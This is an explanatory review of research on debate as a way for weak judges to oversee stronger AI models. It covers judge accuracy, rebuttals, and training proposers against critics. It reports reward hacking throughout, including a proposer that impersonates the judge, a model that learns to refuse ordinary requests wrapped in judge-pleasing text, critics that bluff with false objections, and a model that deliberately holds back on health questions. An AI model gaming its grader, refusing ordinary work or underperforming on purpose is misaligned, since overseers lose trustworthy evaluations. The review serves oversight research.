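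The checking rates come from Claude Opus, which read transcripts and answered a fixed questionnaire. No human reviewed its labels. The sampling error is about 10 to 13 points, far too small to explain the gpt-oss result. A more serious problem is that the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs fail both conditions. To find out whether each condition matters separately, researchers would need to test a judge that doesn't check with a critic better than itself, and a judge that does check with a critic no better than itself.

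### Checking or copying

A judge that copied the critic would get the critic's score. On the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score after debate was within about 3 points of the critic's, so the scores don't show whether the judge checked the critique carefully or copied the critic.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a public account rewritten in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave evidence that weak judges copy the critic. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. Part of the difference must come from the questions, because critics tend to be wrong on hard ones. They still thought the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", even though it was told to verify the solution itself.

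This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same Qwen judge did its own checking in 98% of correct verdicts. Both may be true if the judge traces an example itself but lets the critic choose which one. Whether the judge checks or copies matters for oversight. If it mostly copies, a developer could get nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly, and the labels are only as trustworthy as the critic.

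### Why rebuttals added nothing

The judge's improvement came almost entirely from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge reached the same verdict on 99% of problems for the Gemini pair, 94% for Opus and 96% for the larger Qwen pair. The few changes in verdict didn't improve the scores.

A good opening speech already contains what the judge needs, such as an input on which the program fails. Later speeches can defend or dispute that point, but the judge can settle it by working through the input. The format may also have limited the rebuttals, because neither side could concede or see the other's speech from the same round. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, a rebuttal did help on programming problems but hurt on Lean proofs, so the result may not hold for other formats.

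Rebuttals changed more of the smaller Qwen judge's verdicts, but its error rate barely changed. The judge switched 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections.

More argument without independent criticism didn't help either. To match the computation that debate uses, Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen judges a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution. Macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2 points for the larger pair and fell by almost 6 points for the smaller one.

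A developer who only wants labels can therefore save money by stopping after one critique. Excluding the cost of producing the solution, a full debate between Gemini models cost about $0.49 a puzzle, compared with $0.13 for the critic's opening and a verdict. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this advice to training, where rebuttals might still be useful.

### How much depends on the baseline

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example before ruling. This backfired on some problems. In one case, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge still invented a bug, claiming that an index of −1 would overwrite the end of a list, even though the line of code just above ruled that case out.

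Elasky and colleagues therefore reran the verdicts on the larger Qwen pair's transcripts with simpler instructions, and also with a stronger judge.

| Judge and instructions | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 points |
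| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 points, not significant |

The gain shrank because the judge's scores without a critic rose while its debate scores hardly moved. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for the weaker judge. But simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because that judge produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

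The stronger judge is the same model as the critic, so the rerun removes most of the critic's advantage without changing the speeches. That makes it a better test of the usable-advantage explanation than a comparison between different model families. The result supports the explanation and also suggests a ceiling, since no combination of judge and instructions did better than the critic's own 0.86.

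Showing the judge only the solution can be a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy, where the judge also hears the proposer's explanation. When the Opus proposer explained its solutions, the judge accepted 96% of right answers, up from 65%, but also 70% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Adding the critic lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 47%, still above the 41% for the solution alone. So for Opus, debate improved on the solution alone because the judge accepted more right answers. For the smaller Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 32% of wrong answers when it saw only the solution and 43% after a debate.

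The same problem appears in the mathematics results that Elasky and colleagues added in June, which cover 721 to 745 competition questions per pair.

| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

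Debate clearly beat consultancy for the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairs, bringing the total to five gains in eight comparisons. But all three judges did worse with a consultant than with the solution alone, and for gpt-oss, debate only undid that harm. Of the three, only the larger Qwen judge did better with a critique than with the solution alone.

### Tasks without a reliable answer key

These experiments depend on good answer keys, and a bad key can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, the judge accepted wrong solutions 90% of the time after debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. They traced the increase to faulty tests. One problem described a date range that included both ends, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote sensible code and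 the judge approved it, but the code failed the test.

An automated review then flagged 646 of the 1,140 problems, which makes the explanation credible. But the researchers left this dataset out of their main results after debate did badly on it. Rerunning the same comparison on the corrected problems would show whether the faulty tests account for the whole increase.

There is much less evidence from work that nobody can grade mechanically. A research note on spotting flawed research code found little or no benefit from debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines where unstructured debate stops being useful. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic could help with research proposals by pointing out a hidden assumption or a confounding factor.

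### Two objections to the experiment

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who split their verdicts evenly. Consultancy makes judges agree with the consultant more often, so debate might score higher even if neither format helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

The objection is correct in principle. If half of all answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random has a macro-F1 of about 0.40. But the effect is small in the data. Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score at the acceptance rates of the larger Qwen judge on code, which were 79% after debate and 86% after consultancy. The scores were 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 1 point, whereas the observed gain was 14 points.

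They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, another name for the advantage of being right. J is zero for any judge that decides at random, whatever its acceptance rate. Debate significantly improved J in all five comparisons that had shown a gain, and plain accuracy rose in the same five by 2.5 to 10.9 points. These results answer the objection for those comparisons. J is also the more useful measure for anyone planning to train a proposer.

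The same researcher also described the format as "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some added help, rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was cooperative. They instructed the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and warned that it would lose if the judge upheld a solution it had disputed. They chose this design because a critic that may agree gives a fairer comparison with open consultancy. They plan to train models in both cooperative and zero-sum versions.

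The proposed cooperative version rewards one side and penalizes the other when they disagree, gives neither a reward when they agree, and penalizes both if they agree on a wrong answer. Without an answer key, the judge would have to notice that the agreed answer is wrong. Two models that make the same mistake could therefore agree on it without penalty whenever the judge misses it too.

This objection limits the results much more than the one about scoring. The experiment shows that some weak judges benefit from a competent critic that is trying to be right, but not how they would handle one that is trying to win. All the judges came from the same developer as their debaters and may share their blind spots. Elasky and colleagues said they would test mixed model families and expected shared blind spots to be the larger effect.

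### When the judge already has an opinion

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* started each debate without a strong view, so the study left open what would happen if they had one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested this in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended their assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after reading the debate. At the start, about half held a mistaken general belief about the topic.

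The study recruited 507 people across five conditions. In the condition where one person judged one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. These percentages are consistent with 92 participants, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 afterward.

This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the change suggests. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 9 points above the 48.75% of people who had listened to a consultant, but the groups were so small that the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The improvement within the debate group supports a benefit from debate, but it remains uncertain whether debate works better than consultancy.

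Confident answers were somewhat more often right. When the researchers pooled the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of all answers after a debate were right, compared with 74% of answers given with at least 75% confidence.

Model judges showed no general gain. The table gives the accuracy of six of them when the researchers had not planted any belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
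|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did improve. Gemma's decline is more worrying because Gemma was the weakest judge in the table and did no better than guessing after the debate.

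Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of their judges already knew the facts, so they had little to gain. That would explain why the results differ from those of Khan, Hughes and colleagues, whose model judges couldn't have known the story.

The researchers also gave models a true or false belief in their instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. With a true belief, it rose from 91% to 93%, so in both cases the debate moved the model further toward what it had been told. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with a false belief, rising from 4% to 20%. The instructions asked the models both to adopt the belief and to revise it if they had good reason, so some of this may reflect obedience rather than a failure to follow the argument.

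Using several judges helped people but usually did not help models. Combining individual human verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to conform, and those in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases but a wrong one in only 8.6%. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not come from the models themselves.

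### Judges who defer

A human judge who knows that a model is usually right can accept its answer without weighing the arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that this can make an oversight method look better than it is. They reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and those who sent none did best. Many may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy beats either party alone, but it wouldn't catch the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer.

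Recchia and colleagues then tested 192 people with GPT-3.5. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could consult it answered 69% correctly, and people who also read an argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The test therefore did not show that reading both sides was better than accepting the model's answers.

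In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4 and could check it online, and half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written. The research questions made no overall difference. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers stress that they tested only simple methods, not debates of several rounds. But the results suggest that outside sources alone won't protect a judge who expects the model to be right.

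### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reject a flawed answer without finding what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most oversight experiments can't detect this because they score only the verdict. For example, a judge that rejects a proof because of a harmless change of notation gets full marks if the proof contains an error elsewhere, even though it would also reject a sound proof with the same notation.

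To measure the difference, they collected solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. A model first has to say whether a solution is flawed. If the solution is flawed, a second model compares the error the first model named with the one the experts marked. One group of programming tasks is especially close to judging a critique. The model gets an argument that is right about whether a program is correct but misidentifies the program's errors, and it has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

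Such notes could also show why debate gets worse on harder questions, if it does. Judges might make more random mistakes, which would weaken the reward without pushing the proposer in a bad direction. Or the debaters might rely more on misleading arguments because the truth gives them less of an advantage. The verdicts could look the same in both cases, but training would reward misleading arguments only in the second.

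There is some evidence that correct rejections can be accidental. When Claude Opus reviewed the smaller Qwen judge's transcripts for Elasky and colleagues, it labeled 30 to 75% of the correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. In training, a lucky rejection correctly withholds the reward from a flawed answer, but it teaches the proposer to avoid whatever led the judge to reject the answer, which may have nothing to do with the flaw.

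A debate can also end with an accepted answer that depends on a step nobody checked. In a pilot debate on mathematics, the proposer had to find the largest value of a ratio over a family of sequences. It assumed without proof that a straight-line sequence gave the maximum, and it got the right number. The critic repeated the assumption, checked the arithmetic and approved. The exchange still counts as a success for everyone involved if it is graded against an answer key.

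## Training the proposer against a critic

Training shifts a proposer's mistakes toward those its judge misses. Researchers usually freeze the judge during training, so its weaknesses stay the same while the proposer gets better at exploiting them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found one reason why a proposer learns these weaknesses so easily. When they repeated their training runs with only a fifth of the problems, a model trained on the true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practiced. The gap in reward was much smaller for a model trained on the judge's verdicts. Their explanation is that mathematical skill depends on the particular problem, while a trick that fools the judge tends to work on any problem. A few problems where the trick succeeds may therefore be enough to teach it. In a shorter account of the study, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong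 optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

### Better judges can fail less visibly

One obvious remedy is to have the judge reason before it grades. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this without a critic. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these judges scored responses immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained small language models against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' responses.

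Every judge that didn't reason led to reward hacking. The model's scores from its own judge kept rising, but its scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

A model built from Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround each refusal with text that made judges approve of it. The result had looked like a success until the researchers read the responses. The same kind of response scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to warn it about the pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

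The table compares five of the small judges. An agreement score of 100 means a judge always matches gpt-oss-120b, and 0 means it matches no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement before the judge was used in training | Later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
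| 8B, reasoning, but never shown how gpt-oss-120b reasons | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |

A judge's agreement on ordinary responses poorly predicted what happened when a model trained against that judge. The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking, and the last two judges had almost identical agreement but opposite outcomes.

The rising scores are not reassuring either, because the standard also gave the responses higher scores than they deserved. This is a serious problem for tasks without an answer key, where Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. That measure would have wrongly indicated success in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

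Some reports of reward hacking come from tasks that the model couldn't learn. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reexamines an experiment in which RLHF seemed to teach models to mislead people about stories from QuALITY. The experimenters had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to settle the answer, so training could reward persuasive answers but rarely correct ones. With a newer model and some small fixes, the reward hacking disappeared, though the model still learned very little. A fair test of debate therefore needs problems that the proposer can learn to solve.

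### A winning strategy may go unlearned

The theorems about debate show that an honest proposer can win if it already knows how the judge decides. During training, it has to learn this from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that process. In each round, the debaters receive a question, give an answer, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the correct answer. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers the proposer gives over T rounds.

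One of their examples has a single question that comes up in every round, with two possible answers. The proposer can use either of two arguments:

- With the decisive argument, the judge always rules for the right answer, whatever the critic replies.
- With the weak argument, the judge's ruling depends entirely on the critic's reply.

The proposer has no information about which argument is which. It uses the best strategy available against a worst-case opponent, picking one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeping it until it loses, and then trying another.

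The proposer has a 25% chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic's replies happen to support that answer, the proposer wins every round and never has a reason to try anything else. Averaged over all starting choices, the proposer therefore gives at least T/4 wrong answers in T rounds, or 250 in 1,000. If the critic always contradicts the proposer instead, only the right answer with the decisive argument wins, and the proposer finds that combination after an average of 1.5 losses.

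Lechner and colleagues show that this critic, which supports its opponent, is optimal by a standard from earlier theory, which is based only on the most rounds a critic could lose. A proposer with the right answer and the decisive argument beats every critic in every round, so by this standard all critics are equally good. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses that a debater could have avoided, which they call its *regret*, and prove that the number of wrong answers can't exceed the two debaters' combined regret.

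A critic trained on the reward 1 − r gains from contradicting a wrong answer, so this example doesn't show that such training will fail. The example applies more directly to a critic that concedes too easily and has stopped learning.

Competition itself can also make debaters less accurate. In another example, competing debaters may keep giving wrong answers in half of all rounds, while two debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake.

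Lechner and colleagues also study a judge that sometimes rules wrongly. Suppose the best learner would make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge. If the judge rules wrongly in k rounds, there are problems on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct answer after each round, k corrupted answers add little more than k mistakes in the long run.

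In one simple case, cooperating debaters make fewer than 9 mistakes on average if the judge is reliable, however many rounds they play. If the judge gets an average of 100 rounds wrong, they make at least 150 mistakes on average, which is no better than guessing if there are only 300 rounds. Lechner and colleagues designed these cases to be difficult, so the numbers are not a good basis for predicting how often language models will fail. But they show that a judge can cause far more errors in training than its error rate suggests.

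### The first positive result

Early training experiments tested whether debaters that learn to win make the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

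The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. When GPT-4o replaced the training judge, it ranked the debaters nearly the same way. The consultant's success carried over to GPT-4o much less well, which suggests it had learned to exploit the particular judge it trained with.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Their experiment could therefore show that competition produced more informative arguments, but not that it taught a proposer to choose better answers.

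### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested that in August 2026. The debates followed the same rules as the exchange about the three positive numbers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already learned from worked examples played both sides. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and the other half to measure the results.

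The researchers compared three sources of reward: the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and the answer key. Training on the answer key shows roughly how much the model could improve if every reward were correct.

In the debates, a problem contributed to training as follows:

1. The procedure picks either the solution or the critique at random.
2. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions to the problem, each followed by one critique.
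3. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it.
4. The judge votes on every exchange, and the model learns from the rewards for the part that varied.

About half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and half trained the critic.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell too. The proposer learned to add remarks in which it impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

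With a critic, the proposer's reward rose less, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak. The proposer still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation trick.

A steady win rate doesn't prove that learning has stopped, because both sides may be improving together. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers got better against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and critics got better against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress. This is some evidence that training had settled, but much weaker than the evidence of equilibrium Buhl and colleagues require for a safety case. The comparisons covered only opponents close together in training and couldn't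 reveal a strategy that neither side had tried.

Stable accuracy is the most useful part of the result, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

### What recovering 45% of the gap means

The table shows the highest accuracy that each method reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
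|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.11 percentage points, and the answer key raised it by 4.67. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

In other words, the critic added about 21 correct answers per 1,000 problems, and perfect rewards would have added another 26.

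The 45% figure is much less certain than it looks. The reported margins of error imply that debate adds between 0.7 and 3.5 points. If the three estimates are independent, the share of the gap that debate closes could be anywhere from about 15 to 75%. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as unrelated. The comparison also rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the answer key.

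Comparing peaks slightly favors debate, because a curve that stays high for a long time has more chances to produce an unusually high reading by luck. But the comparison doesn't count the decline that follows the peak when there is no critic. A developer who trained for too long would lose more than 2 points by leaving the critic out.

The comparison is harder to interpret because debate used a quarter of the learning rate used without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning alone would delay reward hacking. It doesn't obviously explain a higher peak, although a lower learning rate can sometimes improve the final result. Training without a critic at the lower rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

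Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with the answer key. One possible reason is that the critic could recognize correct solutions more easily than it could convince the judge about them. When the team trained only the critic and used true answers for its reward, it learned to classify solutions reasonably well if the reward depended on its own verdict, but made only slow progress if the reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

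The rules of the game may add to this difficulty. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic exposes a faulty step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know how to vote.

Two simpler remedies did worse than using the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy later fell sharply.

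### Why the critic may have to keep learning

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also used frozen critics, finished models that didn't learn alongside the proposer. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse. The researchers concluded that training the critic together with the proposer is essential, but they describe these runs in only one sentence and give no figures. The frozen critics were also different models from the proposer, and that difference, rather than the lack of training, might explain the poor results.

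By contrast, in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments on programming problems, an ordinary critic was enough to stop the proposer from exploiting the judge, and optimizing the critic added little. The two results are compatible if a frozen critic works only under light optimization pressure, since best-of-N selection changes the proposer's answers much less than reinforcement learning can.

These preliminary runs are a reason for concern if a company wants to use an older, trusted model as the critic and must keep it frozen so that it stays trustworthy. If the company trains the critic instead, it may have to check again whether it can trust the critic.

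A critic that keeps learning still depends on the judge to correct its bad habits. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported an experiment on how a weak judge slows that correction. They trained a small Llama model to accept false claims about health, even though it could answer the same questions correctly. They then trained it as a critic, rewarding it for correct verdicts, against a frozen proposer that lied about half of the questions.

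The researchers set the judge's strength with c, the probability that it would penalize the critic for accepting a false health claim. Rejecting such a claim always earned the critic a reward of 1, and accepting it earned an average of 1 − c. With a perfect judge, c is 1 and accepting a false claim earns nothing. With c at 0.1, accepting one earns 0.9 on average, so the critic gains only 0.1 by rejecting it. Rejecting a false claim is the better choice whenever c is above 0, but only slightly better when the judge is weak.

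The critic caught 8% of the health lies at the start. With a perfect judge, it caught about three quarters by the end and was still improving. A critic without the bad habit reached about 90% much sooner. The gap between the two critics widened as the judge became weaker.

Lowering c from 1 to 0.5 makes the average penalty smaller and the rewards noisier, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the delay. Brown and colleagues think the smaller penalty probably matters more. A judge that always gave a reward of exactly 1 − c would remove the randomness and settle the question.

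Two real model judges produced slightly worse results than simulated judges that penalized lies equally often. Brown and colleagues suggest that a simulated judge misses lies at random, while a real one may miss the same lies every time. The critic would then never be penalized for accepting those lies. They didn't test this explanation.

### When a rebuttal helps

Earlier results gave little reason to let the proposer answer the critic. Elasky and colleagues found that leaving out rebuttals changed few verdicts and didn't make the judge less accurate. Arnesen and colleagues found that adding a second round, in which the debaters could respond to each other, didn't change their judge's accuracy.

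Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems by itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. The proposer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

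The rebuttal seems to help only when the judge is weak. It made no difference when the standard judge took part in the same kind of training, so training alone doesn't explain the benefit. A judge that can work through the mathematics can test an objection without help. The weakened judge had little ability to do this, and its critics often bluffed, so the proposer's reply may have been the main check on false objections.

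The critics in Elasky and colleagues' debates were not trained to win and were instructed to accept any reasonable solution, so the proposer had less to correct in its rebuttal. The two sides also spoke simultaneously in the later rounds, while Kenton and colleagues' proposer read the critique before replying.

Elasky and colleagues counted correct verdicts on finished debates, while Kenton and colleagues also measured how good the proposer's first answers became after training on many verdicts. A rebuttal that corrects only a few verdicts could still matter if those corrections accumulate, but nobody has tested this directly.

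In its rebuttals, the proposer learned to use bold type and capital letters and to accuse the critic of dishonesty. The rebuttals improved the judge's verdicts and the proposer's first answers, but they did not produce a careful exchange of arguments. A developer who needs only the first answers might accept that, but the debate would be less useful to someone who wanted to learn from it.

### Training a proposer that has instructions to be wrong

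Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate could overcome a simple form of bad intent by instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. Early in training, it jumped to false conclusions without explanation and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Its accuracy started much lower than under ordinary instructions but reached a similar peak, both with and without a critic. By then, its solutions looked like those of a proposer with ordinary instructions.

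The critic again helped by keeping the judge reliable for longer. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

The proposer could probably win more easily by solving the problem correctly than by defending a deliberate mistake. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because the proposer was only told to be wrong and hadn't learned to deceive. They add in their shorter account that debate training depends on starting with a model that isn't already so misaligned that its two copies would collude against the judge.

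The instruction also applied to every problem, so training on every problem helped to undo its effect. Brown and colleagues tested a more selective instruction. They trained a Qwen model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on all subjects. They then trained it by self-play debate, with instructions to keep answering wrongly only on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training set. The model recovered most of its original accuracy on other subjects but recovered much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed that recovery further.

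The judges did not cause the problem, since they usually penalized the deliberate mistakes and replacing one judge with another made little difference. Brown and colleagues also considered collusion as an explanation, but the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others.

What failed was the transfer of learning from one subject to another:

| Share of health questions in training | Accuracy on health with the instruction | Accuracy on health without it |
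|---|---|---|
| None | Hardly improved | Recovered almost fully |
| About 14% | Recovered slowly | Recovered almost fully |
| Half | Recovered as fast as on other subjects | Recovered almost fully |

Brown and colleagues call this *generalisation splitting*. When the model starts by reasoning about how to give a wrong answer, it is in a situation that its training on other subjects never covered, so the correct behavior it learned there doesn't carry over. This can happen even if the model can't fool the judge, and in these experiments it was bad at fooling the judge.

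Adding more health questions solved the problem, but only because the researchers knew which subject to add. A developer wouldn't normally know where a model was holding back. The experiments show that a good average result can hide a subject on which training has barely worked, even when the judge catches the mistakes it sees. They used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how large the effect would be in research work.

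### Better answers from a less reliable judge

Another team reported a smaller training experiment in 2026, in which copies of Qwen3-30B debated before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder part of MATH, a public set of competition questions. In the short format, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. The long format added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic.

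The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but worse than training on the answer key. When a copy of the debaters' model served as the judge, the methods gave similar results. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so the critic could do little to improve its verdicts.

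This is tentative support for debate. Each curve came from a single run, and the team had spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the baseline instructions. It also hadn't compared the trained critic with a frozen one. More runs would have cost about $250 per 100 training steps.

Kenton and colleagues also object that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training and could recognize correct solutions. They believe this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. Under such a limit, a model may become more accurate by learning to make its reasoning fit, without getting better at mathematics.

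The objection makes it harder to say what the Qwen model learned, but it applies to all the training methods, so it doesn't explain why debate did better than the judge alone. The other team also acknowledged that it is hard to find problems with reliable answers that still leave strong models room to improve. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, but their problems and training algorithm are private, so outside researchers can't repeat their experiment exactly.

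The two studies' results differ most on the judge's reliability. In the Google DeepMind study, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for most of training. In the long format of the MATH experiment, the weak judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer kept improving.

This is possible because the training method compared several solutions to the same problem. It subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward, so a solution only had to score above that average to be favored. For example, if the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them five times as often as wrong ones, so training continues to favor them.

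The drawback is a weaker training signal. If four of eight solutions are correct, the judge rejects all eight about 60% of the time, and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. The signal would vanish if the judge rejected correct and wrong solutions equally often. The MATH experiment was moving toward that point because the critic had learned to exploit the judge, but it didn't get there.

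## When attacks on correct answers succeed

A critic whose reward is 1 − r, where r is the proposer's reward, gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. Suppose the proposer solves a problem correctly and would win all eight of the judge's votes. If the critic confirms the solution, it receives nothing. If it raises a false objection and wins one vote, it receives 0.125, and the proposer's reward falls to 0.875. The critic loses nothing by trying, because its reward includes no penalty for false claims.

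Each successful attack on a correct answer takes reward away from it without giving the judge any true information about it. In the earlier invented example, the proposer no longer gained by being right once the judge believed about 42% of spurious critiques.

Critics can invent faults even when they are meant to help people. An early case was CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to point out bugs in code. Elasky and colleagues cite that work as evidence that written critiques help people find real flaws, but also as a warning that critics can hallucinate problems.

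### Instructions lose to the reward

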